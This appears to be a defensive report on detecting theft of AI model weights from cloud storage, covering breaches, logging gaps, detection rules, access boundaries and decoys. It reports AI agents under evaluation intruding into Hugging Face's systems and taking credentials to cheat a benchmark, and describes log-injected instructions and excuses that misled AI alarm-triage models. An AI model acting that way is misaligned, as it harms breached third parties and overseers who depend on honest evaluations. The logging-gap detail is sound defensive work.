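David notes that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three companies' losses. Uber's date of 7 October fits only the first intrusion at Fireworks. Notion received its first warning nine days after the second, but the date of the warning doesn't show when the thieves took its data. Cursor did not publish the date when data was copied from its bucket. The same thieves may have used what they took in early October for several weeks, or different groups may have been involved.

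### How Hugging Face noticed an intruder

Three months before the Fireworks breach, an intruder entered part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the intruder accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. The intruder also collected cloud credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models, but was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data.

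The intruder was a system of AI agents that carried out thousands of actions over a weekend. OpenAI later identified them as its own models, which it had been testing on an evaluation called ExploitGym. The models were looking for answers that would let them cheat on the evaluation. OpenAI's security staff noticed the activity internally, but Hugging Face's team had already detected and stopped it by the time OpenAI contacted them.

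Hugging Face's monitoring uses language models to separate signs of an attack from the many harmless anomalies in its security records. A combination of signals triggered the alarm. Combining signals is well suited to detecting theft with valid credentials, where each request may look acceptable by itself. For example, an unfamiliar address is more suspicious when the same identity has just listed every bucket for the first time.

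AI also shortened the investigation. Hugging Face's analysis agents worked through a log of more than 17,000 events in hours, a job that would usually take days, and identified which credentials the intruder had touched and which of its actions were decoys. The company first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Unlike AI labs, most of their suppliers don't have their own models for such work.

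Afterwards, Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week. Speed matters even more for weights, because a server-side copy that starts on a Saturday will probably finish before anyone reads an alert on Monday morning.

This case is better evidence that detection can work than Uber's or Notion's, because the company that held the data found the intruder itself. But these agents were conspicuous, and a human thief who made a dozen careful requests would give the same monitoring far fewer signals to combine.

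### Keys stored with AI tools

Some AI suppliers other than hosts also hold customers' keys. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway, a program that passes a company's requests to many different AI services and needs a key for each one. In 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM in a supply chain attack, tampering with software that other companies install. CX Today's *Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Companies in Largest AI Infrastructure Breach* (2026) explains that gateways and similar tools can hold or reach credentials for cloud platforms, databases and a company's internal programs.

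The 2,500 companies were possibly exposed, and some may have lost nothing. Each one still had to identify and replace the keys that the compromised program could read. An AI lab may find this harder than most companies, because its engineers try out many new tools. One engineer who installs a gateway on a machine with access to checkpoints can expose the key to those checkpoints.

A similar problem arose in May 2026 at Braintrust, a startup whose product monitors how companies' AI systems behave. *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* (Paganini, 2026) reports that intruders got into one of Braintrust's AWS accounts, which may have exposed the keys its customers use to connect to AI models in the cloud. Braintrust found suspicious activity on 4 May, locked the account, and told customers to replace their keys. Replacing a key prevents further use of the old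 one, but customers still have to check their own logs for anything a thief did before the change.

### Thieves who resell access to models

Fireworks blamed the attacks on criminals who sell access to other companies' AI models. In this practice, known as LLMjacking (LLM stands for large language model), a thief steals a key or token, sells access to the models it unlocks, and leaves the victim to pay the bill. Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant published *The Rise of LLMJacking* on 2 November 2026.

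Greig reports that in some cases Mandiant saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day, and that some organisations lost as much as $1 million before they cut off the thieves. The victims included banks, shops, technology companies and transport firms on three continents.

A reseller of this kind has little use for stolen weights. Just to hold the two-terabyte model in memory, a thief would need 25 AI chips with 80 GB each, and would also have to pay for electricity and keep the system running. A thief with a stolen key can use a system that the victim pays for and runs. Open-weight models are free to download, so stealing the originals from a host is pointless.

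Fireworks' explanation of the motive may not be reliable. It is the company's own claim, and Claims Journal reports that the company gave no information about who was behind the second intrusion. Thieves took chat transcripts and driver's licences from Notion and Uber, even though such data doesn't help them resell model access. They may have copied whatever the credentials gave them access to and planned to decide later what was worth selling.

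Weights also have an advantage for a reseller, because a stolen copy keeps working, while stolen access ends when the victim cancels the key. If the weights are for a leading model that nobody else can offer, a criminal group with enough chips to run it might find the copy more profitable than stolen access. A government or a rival developer would want the weights for reasons other than resale.

One group may break in and another may decide what to take. Google's researchers found that some groups now specialise in breaking into victims' systems, then hand over to others, who sell the access. Someone who wants weights could buy a way into a lab or its host from thieves who only wanted model access. Those thieves might not know that the credentials gave access to anything more valuable.

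### From a stolen key to the weights

A stolen credential gives a thief access to the weights only if its permissions allow it. With an API key that only allows sending prompts and receiving answers, a thief can run up a large bill but cannot download the model.

Cloud credentials can give much broader access. Companies often use models through the same cloud account that holds their storage, and a single identity may have permission for both. A thief who steals that identity's credentials to resell model access also gets access to the storage.

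A host's internal credentials are the most dangerous. The servers that run a customer's model need access to its weights, and so do some of the host's staff and programs, to load new versions and fix faults. At Fireworks, the misuse of internal credentials began with keys in evaluation jobs, and by November thieves had also reached models. A lab can ask its host to use separate identities for billing, evaluation and model storage, so that a thief who gets into one area can't read everything.

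Resellers are easier to notice than a thief of weights, because their customers' use of the models appears on the victim's bill within hours. A lab that sees a spike in charges has reason not only to cancel the key and dispute the charges, but also to search its data-event logs for every file that the same identity read, starting from the first suspicious request. If those logs were not switched on, the lab will know from the bill that someone stole the credentials, but it may never find out whether they also took the weights.

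## The present: which cloud records show each kind of theft

On Amazon's cloud, a new customer automatically gets a log of management actions but no log of who reads its files. For most other records that could reveal a theft, the customer has to turn on a setting, pay a fee or ask another company. Some records also take longer to arrive than others, and some disappear after three months.

### Control-plane logs

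Each control-plane entry in CloudTrail, Amazon's logging service, gives the identity that made the request, the time, the source address, the program used and what was requested. When someone shares a snapshot, the entry also includes the number of the account that gained access.

AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* says that the event history is on by default, is free to view, cannot be altered and covers the past 90 days. Some victims have learned of a theft later than that. Capital One got its tip 117 days after the copying on 22 March 2019. By then, a 90-day history would no longer have included that day's bucket listings. To keep entries longer, a customer sets up a trail, which delivers log files to a bucket, where the customer can store them for as long as it wants. AWS delivers one copy of the management events for free.

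Each search of the default history covers only one account in one region, so a lab with 20 accounts in four regions would need 80 searches to find every snapshot share. AWS records an event in the region where it happened, so the lab also has to check regions where it keeps nothing, in case someone copied a snapshot there before sharing it. A trail that covers all regions removes the need to search each region separately.

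Entries usually arrive within minutes. AWS's *How CloudTrail works* gives an average delay of about five minutes, which is not guaranteed. AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3* gives five minutes for data events and 15 for management events. The two-terabyte model from the earlier examples takes 27 minutes to download at 10 Gbit/s, so an automatic alert could arrive before the thief has finished.

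Google's equivalent is the Admin Activity log. According to Google Cloud's *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs*, Google always writes this log, at no charge, and customers cannot turn it off.

AWS also sells an add-on, CloudTrail Insights, which flags unusual rates of management requests. Sharing a snapshot takes a single request, so Insights is unlikely to detect it, though it might detect an intruder who makes hundreds of requests in an hour.

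### Logs of reads and copies

Each entry in the data-event log records the file and the identity that made the request. AWS says the entry also shows whether the person used a second login factor and whether the request came from another account. These entries are off by default, cost extra and never appear in the free 90-day history, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*. Google's Data Access logs are also off by default, except for its data analysis service BigQuery, and Google can charge for them.

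Customers can reduce the cost of the log by limiting it to certain files or kinds of request. A lab worried mainly about sabotage might log only writes and deletions, but a thief only needs to read the weights to copy them, so this log would not show the theft.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* warns that someone with only the basic log-viewing role can't see the Data Access logs in their default location. An investigator who finds no reads there should check their own role before concluding that nobody read the weights.

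When an outside account reads a file, AWS sends a CloudTrail entry to both that account and the bucket's owner. The owner's entry includes the outside account's number but leaves out the user's identity, according to an answer on AWS's question-and-answer site, re:Post (*Discrepancy between CloudTrail and S3 Access Logs for GetObject events*). The number is usually enough for a lab, which can compare it with a list of its own and its partners' accounts.

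S3 has a second, cheaper record of reads, called server access logs. The customer has to switch them on, but AWS does not charge for delivering them to a bucket. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 server access log format*, an entry includes the file, the requester, the apparent address, the number of bytes sent and whether the requester used a signed link. Since February 2026, entries have also included the AWS region that a request came from (AWS, 2026). If all of a lab's machines are in Oregon, a request from Ireland is worth investigating. For addresses outside AWS, the field contains only a dash.

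A server-side copy produces two entries in these logs, one for reading the original file and one for writing the new one. The owner of the source bucket gets the read entry, which AWS labels as part of a copy, but the fields AWS lists for that entry don't include the destination. If the thief used one of the lab's own identities, the lab's data-event log may contain the destination, because AWS sends each entry to the account that made the request. But a lab that records events only for its own buckets may not get the entry for the thief's bucket.

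Server access logs are also slow and incomplete. AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging* says that most entries arrive within a few hours, that some may never arrive, and that the log is not "a complete accounting of all requests". These logs can therefore confirm a theft but not rule one out, and a thief could finish copying long before the first entry appears.

### Records of key use

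A lab can encrypt its bucket with a key that it manages in Amazon's key service. S3 must then send the key service a decryption request before it can return a file, and CloudTrail records these requests. Unlike ordinary reads, they count as management events, so they appear in CloudTrail's free event history, and AWS doesn't let customers exclude them from it. A lab that never paid to log data events may still find traces of reads from the last 90 days.

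These traces can be sparse because S3 has a cost-saving option that reuses one key for many files. With that option on, there are fewer entries than reads, and the entries identify only the bucket. Since January 2023, S3 has also encrypted all new files by default with keys that S3 manages. Reads of those files leave nothing in the lab's key records, so the lab has to choose its own key to get these traces.

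### Bills, metrics, flow logs and vendors' logs

Bills, usage reports and storage metrics show totals, such as the number of requests or the amount of data sent, but not who made the requests. They can help check other records. AWS notes that its usage reports may include requests missing from the server access logs, so a mismatch between the two may be worth investigating.

A total works poorly as an alarm. If a lab's inference servers load the two-terabyte model 100 times a day, a thief's copy adds only 1% to the day's total.

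Flow logs cover only the customer's own network, so they miss outside reads and server-side copies. AWS can also log "network activity events", which are requests that pass through a private connection between the customer's network and an AWS service. These help if a thief works from one of the lab's own machines. The customer has to turn on both kinds of log.

A vendor's log is the only detailed record of a theft from the vendor's storage. What the log contains, how long it is kept, and what access the customer has to it depend on the vendor, as the Snowflake and Notion cases showed.

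### After someone shares a snapshot

When a lab finds an unexpected snapshot share on AWS, its own log usually shows whether the other account used the share to take data, as well as the permission change that created it. According to AWS, CloudTrail adds one entry to the owner's log when the recipient starts to copy the snapshot and a different one when the recipient makes a disk from it.

However, AWS has an interface for reading a snapshot's contents block by block. AWS states that when an outside account uses it on a shared snapshot, the owner receives no data events, even with data-event logging on. Someone may therefore have read the snapshot even if nobody copied it or created a disk from it. The lab would do better to treat sharing the snapshot as the theft and raise the alarm at that point.

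If the snapshot is encrypted, the lab has two more chances to notice the theft. The first is the separate change to the key's permissions. The second is when the recipient copies the snapshot, which AWS's *Use Amazon EBS snapshots that are shared with you* says they must do before using it. Copying requires the lab's key, so the lab's key records should contain the outside account's requests.

AWS also sends an immediate notification when someone shares a private snapshot, but it goes to the account that receives the snapshot (*AWS's Amazon EventBridge events for Amazon EBS*), which in a theft belongs to the thief rather than the owner.

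### Which record shows which theft

The table below applies to AWS and assumes that the lab logs data events for its weights bucket and encrypts its files and disks with its own key. "The act" means that the lab can see someone taking the data, and "preparation" means that it can see only an earlier step.

| Path | Control-plane log, apart from key use | Data-event log | Key-use records |
|---|---|---|---|
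| Snapshot share | Preparation, and usually the act | Nothing | The act, in most cases |
| Bucket policy change, then an outside account reads the files | Preparation | The act | The act |
| Cross-account copy by one of the lab's own identities | Nothing | The act | The act |
| Signed link | Nothing | The act, when someone uses the link | The act |
| Outside read with stolen credentials | Preparation, if the thief lists the buckets | The act | The act |
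| Theft from a vendor's storage | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

A lab with AWS's default settings has only the records in the control-plane column. It could discover a snapshot share or a changed bucket policy, but someone who already had permission to read the weights could copy them to another account without leaving an entry in those records. The data-event log would record most of the thefts they miss, so it is the most useful record to add.

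The table's last row covers data that the vendor keeps. If the vendor's credentials instead open a bucket in the lab's own account, as happened at Cursor, the theft is an outside read and the lab's logs can show it.

### What published detection rules look for

MITRE published its strategy for detecting transfers between cloud accounts (DET0573) in October 2025 and revised it in May 2026. The part on cloud storage covers flow logs and four management actions: creating a snapshot, copying one, changing a snapshot's permissions, and changing a bucket policy. Other parts cover file sharing through services such as OneDrive, Google Drive and Box.

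Defenders themselves supply a list of outside accounts allowed to receive data, a size above which a transfer should raise an alert, and the time allowed between creating a snapshot and sharing it. The list is probably the most valuable, since it distinguishes a thief's account from the company's backup account. AI labs need to set the size threshold carefully, because the secret part of a customised model may be a fairly small file.

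DET0573 would catch a thief who shared a snapshot or opened a bucket to an outside account. But its log sources for cloud storage don't include reads of stored files, so it would miss a thief who copied the weights using an identity that already had access, or who read them from outside, as in the Capital One theft. It also leaves out the entries AWS writes when an outside account copies a shared snapshot. MITRE's description mentions the creation of Azure's signed links, but the strategy lists no Azure log that would record it.

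Splunk, whose software companies use to search their logs, publishes ready-made searches for snapshot theft. Splunk's *AWS EC2 Snapshot Shared Externally* works like this:

1. It finds each CloudTrail entry for a change to a snapshot's permissions.
2. It reads the number of the account that gained access.
3. It compares that number with the account that owns the snapshot.
4. If the numbers differ, it raises an alert with the user's name and address.

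The rule is simple and needs only the default control-plane log, but it is initially disabled. It treats every other account as external, so a lab that backs up its disks to a second account of its own will get daily alerts until someone adds an exception.

The rule also matches only account numbers. AWS records public sharing as access for a group called "all", so the rule would miss a snapshot shared with every AWS customer. Detection.FYI's *AWS EC2 EBS Snapshot Shared or Made Public* describes a similar rule that covers both cases.

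Splunk's rule runs once an hour, on entries between 10 and 70 minutes old. An alert comes 10 to 70 minutes after the share, which may be too late to stop the recipient from making a copy. The ten-minute margin gives CloudTrail time to deliver its entries, but Amazon's 15-minute figure for management events suggests that some may take longer. A late entry could arrive after the search covering its time has run, and never raise an alert.

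Another search, Splunk's *AWS Exfiltration via EC2 Snapshot*, raises an alert when the same user performs at least two different snapshot actions within five minutes, such as creating a snapshot and changing its permissions. A backup program that creates new snapshots and deletes old ones would also trigger the alert. The search would miss a thief who shared an existing snapshot, because that takes only one kind of action. Splunk recommends adjusting the time period to suit each company.

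Both Splunk searches cover only disk snapshots. A lab that installed only these searches would have no alert for theft from its buckets, where the finished weights usually are.

Some products compare activity with an account's normal behavior instead of looking for a fixed pattern. Palo Alto Networks' *Multiple cloud snapshots export* describes an alert for AWS, Azure and Google Cloud that learns from 30 days of activity. The alert rates downloads of several snapshots as informational, but raises the severity to high if they go to an outside address and are unusual for that cloud project. The number of snapshots is a reasonable clue when a thief is searching for anything valuable, but it is less useful for weights because one snapshot may contain the whole model.

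### Storage at neoclouds

AI companies often train and run models at neoclouds, newer providers that mainly rent out AI chips. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt write in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (2026) that the largest AI companies are building a supply chain with many infrastructure vendors. Training programs save their checkpoints near the chips, so weights can end up in a neocloud's storage even if the lab keeps the final version at AWS.

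Most neoclouds offer storage that accepts the same commands as Amazon's S3, which lets customers keep their existing tools. In Wiz's *S3 Clones in the Neoclouds*, the security researcher Scott Piper compared six such services with the original. Two of them, Cloudflare and DigitalOcean, are better known for general internet services than for AI chips. Piper looked at whether each service can log reads of stored files, and whether a customer can restrict what an access key may do:

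| Service | Log of reads | Restrictions on access keys |
|---|---|---|
| Nebius | Yes | Read-only access |
| DigitalOcean | Yes | Read-only access to chosen buckets |
| Cloudflare | No | Read-only access to one bucket, from chosen addresses |
| Crusoe | No | None |
| Vultr | No | None |
| Lambda Labs | No, and no log of management actions on storage | None |

A lab on AWS can pay for a data-event log, but four of these services don't offer one. If a thief there copies the weights from outside with a valid key, the lab's sensors record nothing and the storage service keeps no log of the reads. A lab using Lambda Labs also can't check for changes to a bucket.

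Such a theft is more likely to succeed when the lab can't restrict its keys. A training machine needs a key to save checkpoints. At AWS, the lab can limit that key to writing new files in one bucket and block its use from unfamiliar addresses. Wiz found no way to narrow a key's permissions at Crusoe, Vultr or Lambda Labs, so an intruder who takes the key from one training machine may be able to read everything the lab stores with that provider. Capital One, by contrast, could have given its firewall a narrower role.

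Cloudflare's customers can't find out who read a file, but they can restrict a key to one bucket and to the IP addresses of their own machines. For a lab that knows those addresses, this restriction may be more useful than a log because it can stop the theft.

Leaked keys are also harder to find. GitHub scans public code for AWS keys and has a process for quarantining them, but it has no such process for these storage keys. Keys from Vultr, Lambda Labs and Cloudflare have no distinctive prefix, so the lab's own security team will also struggle to search for them. Vultr's management interface returns the storage keys whenever an authorised user requests them, so someone who steals a login to that interface can also get the keys to the files. AWS shows a secret key only when it creates one.

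Signed links work on all six services because the way S3's commands work allows them. On AWS, a link can stay valid for up to seven days. On the four services that don't log reads, the lab would have no record that anyone had used a link.

Monitoring tools written for AWS may also give wrong results on other services. On one service, Piper asked for a bucket's access policy and got a list of its files instead. When he tried to delete the policy, the service deleted the bucket. Lambda Labs reports permissions that would make a bucket public on AWS, but Piper could not open the bucket without a key. An automated check for public buckets would raise a false alarm there, so a lab should test its tools on each service before relying on them.

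Piper's study covers only a small part of the market. One directory lists more than 90 providers of S3-compatible storage, according to InfoQ's *S3 Compatibility Doesn't Guarantee S3-Level Security* (2026). Piper also leaves out CoreWeave, which the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis has ranked first among AI clouds. The same ranking put Crusoe in a higher tier than AWS, even though Crusoe has no log of reads. SemiAnalysis rates the clouds as places to rent AI chips, so a lab that uses the ranking to choose a provider still has to check the storage separately.

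Suppose a lab trains its two-terabyte model at a neocloud without such a log, and four months later an outsider warns it that somebody is offering the weights for sale. The lab can replace its keys and question its staff, but it can't find out from the storage service which checkpoints the thief copied, or whether the thief also took the training data from another bucket.

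## The present: detecting the theft of weights from cloud storage

A lab that logs every read of its weights still has to distinguish a thief's reads from those of its own servers. Suppose a lab keeps its two-terabyte model in an AWS bucket, split into 400 files of 5 GB each. It runs the model on 200 servers, and each server loads every file once a day, for a total of 80,000 reads a day.

### What one theft adds to the log

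A thief who copies the whole model adds 400 reads, or 0.5%, to the daily total, no more than a server adds when it crashes and reloads the model. The daily total is therefore a poor way to detect theft here too.

The individual entries are much more useful than the total. AWS says that a data event records the requester's identity, the source address and, for cross-account requests, the source and target accounts. The table compares the servers' ordinary reads with two ways of stealing the model.

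| Field | Servers' daily reads | Copy to an outside bucket with an engineer's stolen login | Download from outside with a server's stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Servers' role | Engineer | Servers' role |
| Source network | Lab's network | Often an unfamiliar address | Outside address |
| Destination account | None | Thief's account | None |
| Identity in the key-use records | Servers' role | Engineer | Servers' role |

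If engineers rarely open the files, 400 reads by an engineer stand out no matter how many reads the servers make. The destination account is even stronger evidence, but the lab can reliably see that account only if it also logs writes by its own identities to buckets it doesn't own.

If a thief downloads the files to one of the 200 servers using that server's credentials, the reads match ordinary reads in every row. Their timing may still reveal the theft. If all the servers load the model at 6 a.m., 400 reads at 3 p.m. are suspicious unless something like a restart explains them. The thief also has to move the weights out of that server, and egress monitoring may detect the transfer.

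Keeping these entries is cheap. The servers generate 2.4 million of them in a 30-day month, and AWS charges $0.10 per 100,000 data events, so the lab pays $2.40 a month plus the cost of storing and searching the log. Some programs fetch a large file in parts, each with a separate request, and with 100 MB parts the monthly charge for data events would be $120.

AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail event logging for S3 buckets and objects* tells customers to be mindful of how long they log data events for a busy bucket. That is poor advice for a bucket of weights, since even $120 a month for logging is tiny compared with the cost of training the model.

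### Fixed rules

A fixed rule flags something that should never happen. The invented lab might start with four:

- Someone gives an account outside the lab's list access to a snapshot or bucket.
- An identity other than the servers' role reads a weights file without an approved request.
- The servers' role reads a weights file from outside the lab's network.
- Any of the lab's identities writes to a bucket the lab doesn't own.

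Secureworks' *Snapshot Exfiltration* describes a commercial rule of this kind. The rule detects when a user gains permission to a snapshot and that snapshot is then copied to another account within a set time. It is on by default for customers who supply their CloudTrail logs.

Fixed rules work best on events like a snapshot share. If the lab never shares snapshots with outsiders, a single log entry recording such a share justifies an alarm. The rule works from the first day because it doesn't have to learn what is normal. But somebody has to think of the rule in advance, and the event must never happen in legitimate work.

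Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured how often that second condition fails. Canale simulated a company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its own systems, with 200 employees, 35 kinds of log and 26 types of attack. In one type, an employee's personal job loads the weights of the company's main model. Several detection methods then read the same logs:

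| Method | Attacks found | False alarms per day | Attacks found if staff accept ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns, each matched against single events | 73% | 4,640 | 0% |
| Fixed rules with exceptions for known harmless activity | 60% | 62 | 52% |
| Learned habits of each person, device and program | 56% | 317 | 7% |
| Rules and habits combined across linked identities | 71% | 19 | 71% |

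The fixed patterns found the most attacks but were useless in practice, because many also matched legitimate staff activity, such as using production tools at night. Adding exceptions removed nearly all the false alarms. However, the rules with exceptions found 85% of the attack types Canale knew about when tuning them and only 22% of the types added later. The combined method's detection rate fell slightly more, from 97% to 30%.

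These results are probably best cases, since every system in the simulation kept good logs. On real, single-source login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's methods found the test attackers only once within the same limit on false alarms.

### Learned anomaly detection

A learned detector learns each identity's habits and flags departures from them. It is most useful when the thief does something the lab permits. Suppose an engineer is allowed to read the weights and does so about twice a month from the office. A thief with that engineer's login reads them at night, from a new IP address, with a program the engineer has never used. The lab may not want a rule against any of these things, but the detector can flag the combination because it is unusual for this engineer.

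In *Towards Improved Anomaly Detection for Cloud Cybersecurity via Graph Neural Networks*, Nandan, Brautbar and colleagues (2026) at the security company CrowdStrike tested such a detector on real CloudTrail logs. They collected 60 days of logs from each of five organisations. For each organisation, they trained a neural network to predict which accounts would use which resources, then ran it on roughly the last three days of logs. They compared it with a simpler detector that counted how often each account performed each type of action and added points for errors and sudden bursts of activity.

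A security expert reviewed every alert from both detectors. Of the neural network's 1,066 alerts, 942 (88%) showed no security risk. The simpler detector raised 3,358 alerts, of which 3,282 (98%) showed none. The network found ten events of medium risk or higher, and the simpler detector found one. Nobody reviewed the events that neither had flagged, so the number of attacks both missed is unknown. The comparison is also weak evidence about rules like the lab's four, because the simpler detector looked for rare events rather than forbidden ones.

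This detector would work less well at an AI lab because it keeps the bucket's name but discards the file's, and it merges identical events within half an hour. A thief who copied all 400 files in that time would produce one event, showing an engineer's account reading the weights bucket. If the engineer had read that bucket before, the event might look routine. Nandan and colleagues saw a similar failure when the network did not flag a person deleting a bucket by hand, because the same account had often worked with that bucket. A lab using this detector would benefit from keeping its weights in a bucket that holds nothing else.

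In Canale's simulation, detection depended heavily on what the detector counted. Three types of attack left only one trace, an unusual volume of data in a single log, for example when a program read a whole database table. No method with a tolerable number of false alarms found any of these attacks. Canale then added a baseline for each identity, table and hour of the day, which found 29 of 39 such thefts without adding false alarms. A version that ignored the hour found 24 and flagged nightly backups as attacks. Canale wrote these baselines after seeing the gap, so the result shows that the gap can be closed but doesn't show whether the baselines would catch anything new.

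False alarms are an old problem. *Practical Machine Learning for Cloud Intrusion Detection* (2017) describes a detector for abnormal programs whose alerts fitted the security experts' own definition of abnormal, yet the same experts found most of the alerts to be false. In response, the paper combines anomaly detection with rules from people who knew the service. Canale's table supports that approach, and a lab can use both methods.

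### The arithmetic of rare events

Thefts of weights are rare, so even a good detector's alarms will mostly be false. If *p* is the share of cases that are thefts, *d* the share of thefts the detector flags, and *f* the share of innocent cases it flags, then the chance that an alarm is real is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

*Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 6.7% for a system that scores behaviour on AWS, which is a realistic value for *f*. About 38% of the false alarms came from staff travelling abroad, 31% from automated software deployment and 21% from administrators working after hours. Fixes for these three causes lowered the rate to 4.1%.

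Suppose the invented lab scores each server once a day and has one theft a year. That gives 73,000 scores for normal activity and one for a theft. With a false-alarm rate of 4.1%, the lab gets about 3,000 false alarms a year, or eight a day, and even if the detector catches the theft, only one alarm in 3,000 is real. Scoring each read separately would produce 3,280 false alarms a day. The rate would probably be lower than 4.1% for servers, because they don't travel, but it would have to be below 0.02% to produce only one false alarm a month.

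Nandan and colleagues' results show the same effect in real logs. Their test data contained about 1.2 million events after merging. The neural network raised 942 false alerts, less than 0.1% of that total (although one alert can cover several events), yet seven out of eight of its alerts were false.

The fixed rule about unapproved reads might also produce one false alarm a month, if an engineer sometimes forgets to register a request. The lab can reach that rate without tuning anything, because the rule ignores the 80,000 reads by the servers. Growth is also less of a problem, because the rule would still check only the engineers' reads if the lab grew to 2,000 servers. In Canale's simulation, by contrast, a tenfold increase in people and traffic cut the share of attacks that one combined method found from 62% to 32%, at a limit of ten false alarms a day.

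Labs can also have an AI model sort the alarms, but the model may dismiss real attacks. Canale had two of Google's Gemini models review alarms and close those that looked harmless. The models closed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also closed every alarm for 31–44% of the detected attacks. They dismissed more attacks when the attackers wrote plausible excuses into the logs, such as a program name that mentioned an authorised repair.

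The results were much better when a fixed policy sent the most serious alarms straight to staff. In three simulations with that policy, 25 of the detected attacks depended on the model's judgement, and the model lost none of them, though it lost four in three later simulations. The lab should therefore not let any AI model close an alarm from one of the four rules about weights.

### Access boundaries

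An access boundary turns a theft with valid credentials into a refused request, which usually leaves a log entry.

AWS's *Perimeter overview* builds the boundary from trusted identities, trusted resources and expected networks. For the invented lab, that comes to four restrictions:

- The lab's identities can use only buckets the lab trusts, so a thief with an engineer's login can't copy the weights into an outside bucket.
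- The lab's buckets accept only trusted identities. If someone edits a bucket's policy to admit an outside account, that account still can't read the files.
- The buckets accept requests only from expected networks, so a server's stolen credentials don't work from the thief's home.
- The lab's private connection to the storage service carries requests only between trusted identities and trusted buckets. A thief on one of the servers can't use it to upload the weights with credentials from the thief's own account.

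AWS applies the restrictions through three types of policy, one each for the organisation's identities, its resources, and the private connections from its networks. A lab that sets only one type leaves some routes open.

A Google Cloud customer can draw a perimeter around its projects. Google Cloud says that a copy between two buckets succeeds if both are inside the perimeter and fails if one is outside. By default, the perimeter also blocks requests from the internet. It doesn't block traffic to other companies' services, so a thief on a machine inside could still send the weights to one, and the lab still needs egress monitoring on those machines.

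Azure has a setting, still in preview, that restricts which storage accounts can be the source of a copy, but it applies to the account that receives the data, which in a theft belongs to the thief. Azure also lets customers forbid automatic replication to another organisation's storage, but this prevents only one kind of copying. To stop copies in general, the lab has to restrict which networks and identities can read from its own storage account.

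Not every refused request appears in a log. Google logs requests that the perimeter refuses. According to Google Cloud's *VPC Service Controls audit logging*, customers can't turn this logging off, but they can keep the entries out of the default log store. On AWS, the data-event log includes requests refused for lack of permission, but AWS says that neither this log nor the server access log shows requests refused by the policy on a private connection.

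The separate log of network activity events fills this gap. Wiz's *How to use the new CloudTrail network activity events* calls it the only AWS log that shows attackers bringing in their own identities and storage to take data out. The log costs the same per entry as the data-event log, so the lab would pay about $2.40 more a month if its servers read the weights over a private connection.

Few companies have a complete boundary. Mooney's *A deep dive into AWS data perimeter misconfigurations* cites a 2025 report by the monitoring company Datadog, which found that about 40% of organisations use one in some form. Most of these apply it to individual resources, and fewer than 1% of them use the organisation-wide policies that AWS recommends. A lab that protects buckets one at a time can easily miss one, such as a bucket where a researcher left an old checkpoint.

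A lab should also check a boundary's limits before relying on it. AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* notes that the organisation-wide policy for resources doesn't cover every resource type, and that customers still have to keep permissions narrow. A thief who stays inside the boundary can read whatever the stolen identity can.

### Exceptions for vendors and backups

AWS trusts a customer's own identities and AWS services acting for the customer, and refuses all others unless the customer makes an explicit exception. A hosting firm that fetches weights from the lab's bucket needs an exception, as does a backup company with its own account, and a thief can use every such exception as a route.

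A narrow exception specifies one identity, one bucket, one direction and the network the requests should come from. For example, an exception for a hosting firm could let one role, connecting from the firm's published addresses, read the 400 files until the contract ends. Google's rules for incoming and outgoing requests allow similar detail. Google also offers a "bridge" between two perimeters, but it works in both directions, so it suits two parts of the same lab better than a lab and its supplier.

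An alarm for copies to accounts outside the lab's organisation often doesn't need an exception for backups. If the lab creates the backup account within its own organisation, backups won't trigger the alarm.

A new boundary will probably refuse some legitimate requests that nobody remembered to allow. Google's dry-run mode logs the requests that the boundary would refuse but lets them through. A lab can run this for a few weeks, fix or exempt what it finds, and then enforce the boundary. After that, refusals should be rare enough for somebody to look at each one.

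### Decoy files

A decoy is a file or bucket that no legitimate program has a reason to open, so a single read is suspicious. The lab has to log data events for the decoy, which costs almost nothing because there should be no reads to log.

Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, connected a decoy S3 bucket to an AI agent. When someone accessed the bucket, the agent gathered the related log entries and wrote an incident report. They staged ten intrusions, which included listing, downloading and deleting files. The agent reconstructed nine completely, and its reports took four to five minutes, most of which was a fixed wait while the system collected events. They scored the reports themselves and had no other system to compare with, so the test shows that the idea works but not how much time it saves.

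They also point out that an attacker chooses some of the text in a log, such as file names, and can write instructions there for the AI agent to read. The prototype had no protection against this. A lab can avoid the problem by having a fixed rule raise the alarm and adding the agent's report to it.

The invented lab could add a decoy as a 401st file in the model's folder. A thief who copies the whole folder would read it, but one who knows how the model's files fit together would skip it. A complete fake model with a tempting name, in its own bucket, is more likely to attract a thief who is exploring. If the lab has four real models and one fake, a thief who takes one at random has a one-in-five chance of picking the fake.

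Decoys can't detect a thief who already knows where the real weights are, such as an employee or an intruder who has read the servers' start-up scripts. Manivannan and Alharthi accept this as unavoidable. Backup programs and security scanners also open every file they can reach, so the lab has to exempt their identities or keep them away from the decoy.

### Keeping the logs out of a thief's reach

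An intruder with enough permissions can switch off the data-event log or delete its files. AWS suggests storing data-event logs in a bucket that belongs to a separate account. If the lab's storage administrators have no access to that account, a thief with one of their logins can stop new entries but can't delete the old ones. AWS also offers integrity validation for log files, which shows whether anyone has changed or deleted a file since AWS delivered it.

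Changes to logging warrant a separate alarm. Most of the medium-risk events in Nandan and colleagues' study involved accounts, probably belonging to people, that changed or deleted logging policies. The neural network found six of these and the simpler detector found none, but a fixed rule would have caught any changes to logging that the lab had listed in advance.

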